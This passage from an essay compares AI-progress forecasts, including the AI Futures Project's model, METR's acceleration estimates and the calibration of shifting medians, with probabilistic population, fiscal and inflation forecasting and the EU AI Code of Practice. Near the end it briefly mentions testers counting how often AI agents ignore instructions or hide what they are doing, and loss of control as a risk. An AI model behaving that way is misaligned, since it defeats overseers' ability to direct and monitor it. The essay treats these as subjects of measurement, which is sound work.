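A broader check suggests that forecasts will shift towards faster progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd's own forecasts from March 2025 were also too slow.

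Even forecasters who predict test scores perfectly might not be able to tell when AI will match people at most work. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* shows that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to forecast higher scores. But Lifland and Ege Erdil, who has argued that human-level AI is decades away, disagree mainly about what the scores mean, so both could forecast next year's results correctly and still give dates for human-level AI that are decades apart.

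### How the AI Futures Project gets a distribution

The AI Futures Project's model is the nearest thing AI has to a cohort-component simulation. In the model, chips, human researchers and AI systems together produce better algorithms. These produce better AI, which then does more of the research. It works in roughly these steps:

1. Each author gives a median and a range for the uncertain inputs.
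2. A computer draws a value for each input, simulates the future that follows and repeats this many times.
3. The authors set the point at which AI can do all the coding in three different ways, using task length, coding speed-up or company revenue, and each author decides how much weight to give each method.
4. They adjust the result by hand.

Some of the adjustments are large. Brendan Halstead's model forecast was a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by 2035. He thought this was too confident and reduced the figures to 60% and 80%. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. Kokotajlo moved his one month earlier.

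The three methods gave nearly the same date, which struck Kokotajlo, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they share the same simulation and the same authors. The authors admit that they may have unconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed their views, and Lifland had seen the results of a simpler version before he chose his speed-up figures. Kokotajlo also chose his five-month doubling time partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. In the discussion of the essay *Broad Timelines*, one forecaster said he usually states numbers close to his own view, before deferring to others, so that people don't end up deferring to numbers that already reflect deference.

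In August 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same model to forecast when an Automated Coder would arrive. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030. Commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog, one of its authors guessed that the biggest difference outside the model was "a pure vibes-level difference" about where coding agents were heading.

When METR's findings about Anthropic came out in November, the group kept only the simulated futures in which AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 that month. Sanderson and colleagues had used the same method when they sorted population paths by later events. In the futures the group kept, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

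The problem is that few simulations had a speed-up that large: fewer than 4% of the August runs, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the fastest of the three. O'Neill had the same problem with his climate storylines. The simulations that qualify also have the most extreme inputs, so they are better evidence of the model's extremes than of a typical fast future.

### The curve that reaches infinity

Critics attacked the earlier model, which Lifland and Jurkovic published alongside *AI 2027*, for the shape of one of its curves. The model was the part that looked scientific, but Lifland told AXRP that the scenario's date didn't depend much on it and that it was mainly an explanation of the authors' reasoning.

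In the version of the model that extended METR's trend, AI starts with tasks of 15 minutes. Lifland put a 45% chance on steady doubling, 45% on doubling that gets faster and 10% on doubling that slows down. In the faster case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes T months, all the doublings that will ever happen take

T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = T / (1 − 0.9) = 10T

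With T at 4.5 months, that is 45 months, so a curve that starts in March 2025 reaches tasks of infinite length in December 2028, whatever task length it starts from. The table shows when AI would reach tasks that take ten working years, leaving out any speed-up of research by AI.

| Task length in March 2025 | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | April 2031 | April 2028 |
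| 1 second | About the end of 2034 | September 2028 |

If AI in 2025 could only handle tasks 900 times shorter, the faster curve would delay the result by only about five months, so the 2025 data aren't supporting that result. The model also gave the 10% no range, although it affected the result more than most of the inputs that had ranges.

There were some reasons to expect faster doubling. METR's recent trend was faster than its long-run trend, and for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks seems a smaller step than going from one-day to two-day tasks. Neither reason supports 10% in particular.

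*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* reports general agreement that the critique was of high quality, and Lifland revised the model in May 2025. His median for a superhuman coder moved from 2027 to 2029 in one version and from 2028 to 2030 in the other, although little had happened in AI that month. The group later found a bug in its code that had made the second version's median about nine months too early. The replacement model of December 2025 pushed full coding automation back another three to five years. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), this was largely because the new model assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point.

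When an agency revises a population projection, it changes the fertility rate but keeps the same equation. Here the equation itself changed, and the result moved by more than many published population intervals would allow.

However, the corrected dates have done worse than the ones they replaced. In August 2026 Lifland wrote that his own forecast of 2030 looked more accurate than the old model's December 2028. By November he expected AI to reach a harder milestone in 2027. The critics were right that the method couldn't justify an early date, but the early date may well turn out to be close.

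### Do the medians stay inside their own intervals?

The table shows how the two main authors' median forecasts have changed. In the first row, "coding" means a superhuman coder. In later rows, it means an Automated Coder, a slightly easier milestone.

| | Kokotajlo, coding | Lifland, coding | Kokotajlo, AGI | Lifland, AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | – | 2030 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | – | – | End of 2029 | 2033 |
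| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | – | – |
| November 2026 | 2027 or earlier | 2027 or earlier | 35–65% chance before 2028 | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

The last row comes from a joint forecast by Lifland and colleagues, who all thought in November that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and an Automated Coder should come first. The 35–65% range covers all the authors, and the more cautious ones will have medians later than 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the spring revision to a new version of METR's tests, faster results from new models, and Kokotajlo's impression of one of those models, Claude Opus 4.6, which led him to cut the task length he thought necessary from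 three years to one.

A median can move without the forecast being at fault, as the population forecasts with later starting dates showed, but there is a limit on how often it should move far. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that AGI will arrive before 2030. If the median later falls below 2030, the forecaster now puts that chance at 50% or more. A calibrated forecaster's later probabilities must average 10%, so this can happen at most one time in five. If it happened more often, the average would exceed 10%. In general, the chance that a median ever moves earlier than its original q-th percentile is at most 2q%. The same limit applies to moves past the matching late percentile, which is the 90th when q is 10.

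The April 2025 forecasts pass this test. Lifland's 80% interval for a superhuman coder ran from 2026 to after 2050, and every later median has fallen inside it. The November 2026 median is within about a year of the lower end, but 2026 was nearly over by then, so the median could hardly have fallen below that end and we learn little from the forecasts passing.

The August 2026 forecasts come closer to failing. Lifland's interval for the arrival of an Automated Coder was June 2027 to October 2070. Three months later his median was in 2027 or earlier, so it had moved from the middle of that interval to about its lower limit. Kokotajlo's interval was January 2027 to April 2030, and his median hardly changed.

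Older forecasts give a clearer result. According to the AI Futures Project's record of past views, in 2021 Lifland gave roughly a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2060 and a bit more than 10% by 2036. By mid-2024, his median for AGI was 2035. The two milestones aren't quite the same, but if we treat them as equivalent, a calibrated forecaster should make a shift this large in little more than one case in five.

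The speed-up is the worst miss. In August, Kokotajlo's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November, but the group then estimated that it was. By the same rule, a calibrated forecaster should be this surprised at most 8% of the time. The other authors had been further off. The model was meant to simulate how AI speeds up AI research, so it failed at its central task.

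The estimate behind this surprise is uncertain. METR put the acceleration at Anthropic at 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and guessed that perhaps 80% of the extra speed came from AI. That makes AI's contribution 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7 times. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were, its estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1, AI's contribution would be 1.08, and the August model would have nothing to explain. METR also looked for other causes and ruled out faster growth in computing power, but Anthropic removed the evidence for this from the public version.

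If the failures are real, the distributions were too narrow on the fast side, but it doesn't follow that today's forecast is wrong or that 2027 is too early. A planner should widen the authors' current ranges in both directions, because the group has also been wrong the other way, as when both authors moved their AGI dates later during 2025. Demographers have failed similar tests. Insee's central projection for 2070 is now below the low variant it published ten years earlier. But that shift took ten years, while Lifland's coding median moved more than two years in three months.

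### Are the numbers too weak to use?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should ignore estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. They consider three ways in which someone might get such a number:

- An insurer uses past cases, but there are no past extinctions by AI, and comparisons with other species or technologies are too loose.
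- An astronomer uses a theory, as with the chance of an asteroid strike, but nobody has a theory of how advanced AI behaves.
- A forecaster uses judgement, which is worth something if the forecaster has a good record on similar questions.

These are close to the demographers' three sources (past errors, models and experts), and for extinction only experts are available. It is also hard to build a track record for experts on such small risks. To tell a forecaster whose 1% risks happen 1% of the time from one whose 1% risks never happen, we would need about 300 such forecasts. Even then, there is a 5% chance that none of the first forecaster's risks would happen (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Superforecasters' success with elections is therefore weak evidence that their 0.38% estimate of extinction risk is accurate.

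Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that legitimacy requires a government to give people reasons they can examine when it restricts what they may do, and that a number without a supporting argument isn't a reason. Lutz similarly asked demographers to accept only estimates that come with public arguments.

The usual reply is that a government can't avoid relying on an estimate, just as the labour ministry couldn't when it decided about retraining, and that keeping the estimate out of the documents only protects it from criticism. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, defends probabilities for unique events more generally in *In Continued Defense of Non-Frankfurtian Probabilities* (2024). He argues that they are just a more exact way of saying "unlikely" or "fairly likely", and that people who state them for many unrelated events can be checked across the whole set.

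Which side is right depends on the decision. Suppose a group of governments could cut the chance of an AI disaster costing 100 trillion dollars by a fifth. If the programme costs 1 trillion, it is worth paying for when the chance is above

1 / (0.2 × 100) = 5%

The tournament's superforecasters gave a 2.1% probability to a disaster of roughly this kind, and its AI specialists gave 12%. These estimates fall on opposite sides of the line, months of debate didn't bring the groups together, and their accuracy on near-term questions doesn't show which to believe. In this case the probabilities don't help, as Narayanan and Kapoor say. But if the programme costs 200 billion, the line is at 1% and both estimates are above it. The sixfold disagreement then doesn't matter, and a government that ignored the forecasts would lose a good argument for acting.

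Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour policies that make sense across a wide range of views about the risk. That is sensible, but someone has to check which policies qualify, and the quickest way is to write down the range and see which ones make sense at both ends.

### Records that could start now

Forecasters can get a track record on AI much faster than on population, because the answers arrive within months. Several quantities would be suitable:

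- the computing power in the largest data centres, for which planning and electricity records exist;
- the length of task AI can complete, on a version of METR's tests that stays fixed;
- the revenue of the leading companies, and the share of working hours in which people use AI;
- the speed-up of programmers, measured in trials that assign people to work with or without AI at random, so that sceptics don't select themselves out.

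METR's estimate of the overall speed of progress also belongs on the list. That speed is harder to measure, but at least one company has a rule that depends on it. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to the research. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it. Outsiders could use a forecast of that speed, with an 80% interval, to judge when to expect the next such crossing.

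Forecasters would publish intervals for, say, five quantities every quarter, and someone else would grade them with the interval score. The results would not be independent, because a single breakthrough raises several of the quantities together. If the errors within a quarter have a correlation of 0.5, the five results are equivalent to 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7, independent ones. Assuming no link between quarters, three years would supply 20 independent results. It would take four and a half years to collect the 30 needed to tell an 80% interval that covers 80% of outcomes from one that covers 60%, whereas demographers have waited 25 years for their results.

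Loss of control can't go on this list, because there might be no second case to observe after the first. Testers can count how often AI agents ignore instructions or hide what they are doing under fixed conditions, and forecasters can predict that count. Nobody yet knows how the frequency in tests relates to the chance of a disaster outside them, so a government that wants a probability for the disaster will still have to rely on judgement.

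## What planners and policymakers used

Demographers' probabilities also rest partly on judgement, but a few statistical agencies publish them. Planners in those countries can choose between a probability distribution and a set of variants, and some have had that choice for more than 25 years.

### Which agencies switched

In 2004 Lutz and Goldstein wrote that the national agencies of Norway, the Netherlands, Finland and Austria had published fully probabilistic population forecasts, and that others, including the United States, planned to. Few of these agencies seem to have made it a regular practice. About 15 years later, Cameron, Dunstan and Cook wrote in *The development of uncertainty in national and subnational population projections* that New Zealand was one of only a few countries whose agency makes its official projections this way. The only other country they named was the Netherlands.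 Italy's agency, Istat, also switched in the late 2010s.

The United Nations went furthest in adopting probabilistic projections. It published experimental versions for world population online in November 2012 and made them official in July 2014, according to *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (Raftery, 2014). Raftery's team developed the method with the UN. The newest revision, *World Population Prospects 2024* (United Nations, 2024), includes probabilistic projections of migration for the first time and gives an 80% chance that world population will peak this century. The UN's first probabilistic results had shown a peak to be unlikely, so anyone who relied on them has seen the forecast reverse.

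The UN still publishes low and high variants that put fertility half a child below and above the medium projection, along with "what if" projections such as one with no migration. The half-child gap is the same for every country, however uncertain the country's fertility is. If the UN's errors ten years ahead were like those that Keilman and Pham found in Nordic forecasts, the low-to-high range would contain Norway's fertility rate about 77% of the time and Finland's about 99% of the time. The UN's users can look up a probabilistic interval for each country, but they can also keep using the old range.

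### Why the Census Bureau went back to scenarios

In the early 1980s, staff at the US Census Bureau discussed with Keyfitz and the statistician William Kruskal whether to publish true error ranges. They decided that theory, data and computers weren't good enough yet. By 2003 Bureau staff thought it was time to publish them, and Long and Hollmann's paper in Lutz and Goldstein's collection sets out the plan.

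The Bureau would simulate three groups: Hispanic people, non-Hispanic Black people and everyone else. For each group it would forecast the average age of women having a first, second, third and fourth child, and how widely those ages varied. That makes 24 numbers for fertility alone. Modeling how they move together requires 24 variances and 276 covariances, and the Bureau had only 20 years of data, because population figures before 1980 didn't record Hispanic origin. Covariances calculated from 20 observations of 24 quantities imply that some combinations of the quantities never change, which can't be right. Long and Hollmann accepted that the Bureau would have to assume some of the covariances.

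Users also wanted more detail than the simulations could supply. The 2000 census let people choose more than one race, which created 62 combinations of race and Hispanic origin, up from eight in earlier projections. The Bureau planned to simulate the three large groups, then split them using fixed assumptions. It would have had to drop separate projections for people born in the US and people born abroad.

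Long and Hollmann wanted a deterministic fallback in case the work wasn't finished by the end of 2003, and the Bureau seems to have needed it. In 2004 it released projections that the Census Bureau's *2004 Interim National Population Projections Tables* (2004) call an interim product for users' "immediate needs". According to the Bureau's *Interim Projections of the U.S. Population*, they used the previous projections' assumptions with slightly lower fertility, slightly higher immigration and the same mortality. The most likely reasons the Bureau needed the fallback are the shortage of data and the demand for detail, which were already making the plan hard to carry out.

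The Census Bureau's *U.S. Population Projected to Begin Declining in Second Half of Century* (2023) gives a 2100 population of 366 million in the main series, which the Bureau considers the most likely, and 435, 319 and 226 million in the alternatives with high, low and zero immigration. In *A Changing Nation*, the Bureau explained its choice of migration scenarios for the previous series by saying that political and economic conditions are "nearly impossible to anticipate", which is the deep-uncertainty argument applied to migration.

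The Census Bureau's population projections now vary only immigration and don't explain why the Bureau leaves out fertility and mortality. Lutz and Goldstein used to complain that agencies varied only fertility. Deaths overtake births in 2038 in the Bureau's main series and between 2033 and 2042 in the alternatives, but that range doesn't include uncertainty about how many children women will have.

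### What Australian users asked for

Australian users say they want both detail and ranges, although the Bureau's decision suggests that users care more about detail. Grossman, Hosseini-Chavoshi and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Australian Demographic Projection Users*, questioned 62 people who had used projections at work in the past five years, 37 of them in government. Forty-four of the 62 (71%) wanted projections to come with uncertainty ranges such as prediction intervals, as did 78% of those in government. The researchers then asked the 44 how they would use the ranges, allowing more than one answer.

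| Use of the range | Share of the 44 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the uncertainty | 61% | 27 |
| Focus on the average projection and use the range to judge its accuracy | 50% | 22 |
| Use it in calculations, but don't know how yet | 25% | 11 |
| Use it in calculations, and know how | 6.8% | 3 |

Only three people could have done what Lutz and Scherbov imagined an Austrian pension official doing. Half would still have focused on the central figure, as Long and Hollmann expected their own users to do. There is more hope for the eleven who want to calculate but don't know how, because the rule for choosing a percentile takes only a few minutes to teach.

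Among the 49 people whose latest projection was of population, 47% had used it for scenario analysis, more than for any other purpose. The figure was 62% in government and 20% among academics. It's less clear what they meant by scenario analysis, which could be feeding an agency's high and low series into a hospital model or writing a story about a recession and a closed border. The survey shows that planners like to vary the assumptions, but gives little evidence of whether they want stories. A few of those who were only partly satisfied with their projections did ask for scenarios that cover policy changes and events such as a pandemic.

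The sample is small, and Grossman and colleagues advise caution. If the 44 were a random sample, the true share who know how to calculate with a range could be anywhere from about 1 to 19%. But the sample wasn't random, because the invitation was passed on through professional contacts. Nearly two thirds of the 62 were data analysts, and only 13 described themselves as policymakers. Some worked at the Australian Bureau of Statistics, which makes many of the projections. People like these probably know more statistics than the officials they advise, so the 71% and the 6.8% are both likely to be higher than the true shares among decision-makers.

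### New Zealand after the switch

New Zealand's statistical agency, Stats NZ, publishes percentiles in its official projections, and in 2015 it extended them from the national population to the labour force and ethnic groups. Cameron and colleagues, one of whom works there, say the agency wanted projections that were easier to interpret more than it wanted more accurate ones. In its 2016 projections for 2068, the 90% interval is 12% either side of the median for the number of people aged 65 and over, and 28% for those aged 15 to 39. A planner can see that building hospitals for the elderly is less risky than building universities. Dunstan and Ball (2016), in *Demographic Projections*, report that the change was easier than other agencies might expect, because an agency can start with one kind of projection and model some of the inputs simply.

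The Treasury is one of the main users. *Long-run Fiscal Projections under Uncertainty*, a study of New Zealand, shows how it could work with probabilities. The study simulates government finances in an ageing country and gives the probability that debt will exceed a chosen share of GDP in each year under a given tax or spending policy. The uncertain inputs are the world interest rate, productivity growth and two kinds of government spending. The model includes population ageing but doesn't treat it as uncertain.

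The Treasury's *2016 Statement on the Long-Term Fiscal Position* used two projections. One showed what ageing would do to public debt if governments borrowed to cover the cost, and the other showed how they could contain it. The first put net debt at about 206% of GDP in 2060. In *The usefulness of the financial projections*, a critical commentary on the two, the Office of the Auditor-General found it hard to imagine that the first projection's assumptions, such as tax revenue staying at 28.6% of GDP, would hold for 40 years. It also compared the four statements the Treasury had published by then. Projected net debt in 2050 was 99% of GDP in the 2006 statement, 223% in 2009, 119% in 2013 and 124% in 2016.

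The auditors asked for a set of plausible scenarios that combine several challenges and opportunities, rather than a range, even though a figure that more than doubles in three years and then nearly halves seems to call for one. In one of their own examples, they assumed four more economic shocks before 2060 because New Zealand had gone through three in two decades. This raised projected net debt in 2060 to about 290% of GDP.

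The auditors could easily have given this scenario a probability. They assumed a shock every seven to eight years. If shocks arrive independently at that rate, a 40-year period has about a 78% chance of containing at least four. They also cited an International Monetary Fund finding that countries suffer a significant fiscal shock every 12 years on average, which lowers the chance to about 43%. A finance minister would probably want to know that 290% isn't a remote possibility at either rate. The calculation is rough because it treats the shocks as equally damaging and takes their frequency from very few cases, but the auditors had already relied on the same frequency to settle on four shocks.

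Local councils have to estimate how many homes they'll need, and the Ministry for the Environment's *Updated technical advice on using Stats NZ population projections*, from December 2023, explains which figures to use. Stats NZ provides percentiles for the country, but only low, medium and high projections for regions and districts. Councils can combine the national median with the local medium, but the national high and low don't match the local ones. A council that wants consistent figures therefore ends up using the central case.

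The ministry normally recommends the newest projections, but it made an exception here because they "wildly underestimate" migration in the short term. It told councils to use the previous round for short-term work, or a scenario with higher migration from the new one. So when the probability distribution was inaccurate, officials turned to a scenario to replace it. Stats NZ publishes several scenarios alongside its percentiles, including one with no migration and one with very low death rates.

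Councils can also commission their own projections. Cameron and colleagues describe how the University of Waikato made projections for councils that thought the official figures were too low, and let local planners help choose the assumptions. The planners' beliefs were "often aspirational rather than realistic". A later version of the method limited their influence on the result.

Cameron and colleagues suggest that a council with two competing projections average them, giving more weight to the one with the narrower interval. This is risky because a narrow interval can come from overconfidence. Applied to the two forecasts of the French population in 2050, the rule would give 88% of the weight to the narrower one, which has already fared badly against actual French fertility.

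### Five kinds of user

Raftery looked at five cases in which people had used probabilistic forecasts with some success and sorted potential users into five types. The table adds an example of an AI planner for each type.

| Raftery's type | What this user needs | An AI planner in the same position |
|---|---|---|
| Low-stakes user | One best forecast | An office choosing this year's AI training course |
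| General assessor | A rough idea of how reliable the forecast is | A minister reading a briefing on AI progress |
| Change assessor | A range that shows when a new result is surprising | A public institute tracking the length of task AI can complete |
| Risk avoider | A percentile far out in the tail | A regulator that wants the chance of a disaster below a fixed limit |
| Decision theorist | The whole distribution, and the cost of each kind of error | A labour ministry funding retraining places |

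The risk avoider has the best success story, which comes from the International Whaling Commission. The commission lets Inuit communities hunt bowhead whales but limits the catch so that the population can recover. It needs to know how many whales hunters can take in a year without the population shrinking. Until 1991 its scientists ran a model of births and deaths with high, central and low inputs, and treated the spread of results as a rough interval. They then rejected this method as statistically invalid, because nobody could say how likely the range was to contain the true number, and a decision could be riskier than it looked. The commission was acting on the same objection that demographers raise about variants.

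Raftery and his colleagues built a probability distribution instead. The scientists recommended its 5th percentile as a ceiling for the quota. Despite its history of bitter arguments, the commission, mostly ministers and civil servants from 40 countries, agreed on a quota slightly below that. Over the next ten years the whale population grew and the hunt continued. The growth doesn't prove that the distribution was right, since any low enough quota would have allowed it. Raftery notes that the commissioners mostly ignored the rest of the distribution, so using it took no more effort than using a single forecast.

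Raftery's own university department has to offer places to graduate students before it knows how many will accept or how much money it will have. It had been making too few offers and losing about four teaching posts a year to other departments. Raftery calculated that with 20 offers it was as likely to lose posts as to have students it couldn't pay. The head of department made 23, which cut the chance of losing posts to one in three, and the department found money for everyone who came. Raftery worked out afterwards that this choice made sense if losing a post was twice as bad as having to fund an extra student. The rule for school places gives the same result, since a two-to-one ratio means planning for the 67th percentile. Everyone involved was a statistician, but no one had stated the ratio at the time.

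None of Raftery's five cases included a true decision theorist, someone who assigns a loss to each outcome and minimises the expected loss. His example of one is a wind energy company that bids to supply electricity and pays a penalty if it falls short. The whaling scientists considered the method but decided that countries would never agree on how to weigh a dead whale against a community's food. AI planners would have the same trouble weighing jobs against public safety, so they are more likely to agree on a limit, such as a 5% chance of harm, than on how much each harm should count.

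In AI, the planner who most resembles the whaling commission is the regulator trying to prevent a disaster. That regulator needs the far tail of a distribution, for which AI forecasters have the least evidence, whereas the commission had counts of whales and an equation for births and deaths. Change assessors are better off, because an institute that publishes an 80% interval for next year's task length can raise the alarm when a measurement falls outside it and can learn within a few years whether its intervals are reliable.

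Raftery was optimistic that people would use probabilistic forecasts once they existed, quoting "Build it and they will come". His evidence was about 10,000 downloads a month for the UN's experimental projections and two million visits to a weather website. Downloads show interest, but he admitted that nobody yet knew how planners would use the UN's figures. His list of forecast users also covers people who already use probabilities and leaves out officials who want to find out how a policy might fail. The British AI scenarios are meant for those officials.

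### The Bank of England gives up its fans

The Bank of England moved in the opposite direction in 1996, when it began publishing its inflation forecasts with fan charts. Coloured bands on these charts spread out from the most likely path to show the range its committee thought probable. In May 2021 the Bank expected inflation to rise a little above its 2% target and then come back. Inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022, and the Bank later asked Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, to review its forecasting.

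Bernanke (2024) made 12 recommendations in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*. According to MNI's *Bernanke review tells BOE to shift to scenario analysis*, he wanted the Bank to eliminate the fan charts because they had "weak conceptual foundations" and got "little attention from the public". He also wanted it to put less emphasis on its central forecast and regularly publish alternative scenarios.

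The Bank committed to acting on all 12. Robinson reported in *BOE's New Scenarios Risk Clouding Rate Message* that by October 2024, members of its rate-setting committee had begun to explain what they would do under different scenarios. The Bank has since adopted the approach, and former committee members told Central Banking that it suits uncertain times (*BoE's scenarios are best way forward, say ex-MPC members*). The Bank has kept its central forecast, and its *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for November still sets out the inflation projections that the committee uses to decide on interest rates.

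Scenarios were misread too. Robinson pointed to the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, who told the *Guardian* early that October that the Bank could cut rates more aggressively if the news on inflation stayed good. The pound fell by about 1% that day. Traders seem to have focused more on the possible outcome than on the "if", much as newspapers did with *AI 2027*.

The Bank's change is fair evidence that a public institution can publish probabilities for decades and find that few people read them. It's only weak evidence that scenarios work better, because the Bank switched after a very bad forecast and nobody has compared the decisions it made under each format. The change also made the forecasts harder to evaluate, since outsiders could check how often inflation fell inside the fans but can't score a scenario without a probability. Aikman and Barwell (2026) collected reactions from economists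 who follow the Bank and found them still debating whether the committee should publish its preferred path for interest rates.

Scenarios also help a central bank tell the public how it would respond to different conditions, a use they don't have for most planners. The Bank sets interest rates, and investors want to know what it would do if wages kept rising or demand collapsed. A department using the British AI scenarios would have to publish its own response to each one before companies and workers got the same benefit.

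### What AI scenarios have changed so far

In a few cases outside AI, a decision can be traced to a forecast. The whaling quota is one. Cameron and colleagues describe another from the 1970s, when New Zealand's electricity planners were considering nuclear power. Their population projections didn't yet fully reflect a rapid fall in births. By the time a Royal Commission reported in 1978, the projections were lower, and hydroelectric power looked likely to be enough. That decision involved a single projection, without a range or a story.

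It's hard to find an equivalent for the British AI scenarios. Departments have had the current set for only about six months, and the best-known use is the Department of Health and Social Care's shortened version. Shortening the set took judgement about which futures deserve attention, but it wasn't a policy decision. Better evidence would be a record showing that officials changed a budget or rule after it failed in a specific scenario.

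The European Union has written scenarios into what it asks of AI companies. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary code that developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most advanced models and four main risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each risk, a company that signs agrees to:

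- write scenarios of how the harm could come about;
- use the scenarios to build a model of the risk;
- estimate the probability and the severity of the harm.

The code calls for both scenarios and probabilities, but it is much stricter about scenarios. A company can express its estimate as a probability distribution, a score, or a cell in a table, and it can use words instead of numbers, such as "unlikely, with high impact."

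Companies must also estimate when they will build a model that reaches a higher risk level than any they have now, and may give a range of dates or a distribution. This part of the code is the closest to a forecast and the easiest to check, because the model will either arrive in the stated period or not.

Letting companies describe likelihood in words makes sense for loss of control, where nobody has the data to estimate a percentage, but it makes companies hard to compare. Suppose two of them describe the same cyberattack, with damage of 10 billion euros, and both call it unlikely. If one means 1% and the other 15%, their expected losses are 100 million and 1.5 billion euros, yet the EU's AI Office, which supervises the companies, would see the same word in both reports. Even rough numbers would let officials ask each company for the reasons behind its figure.
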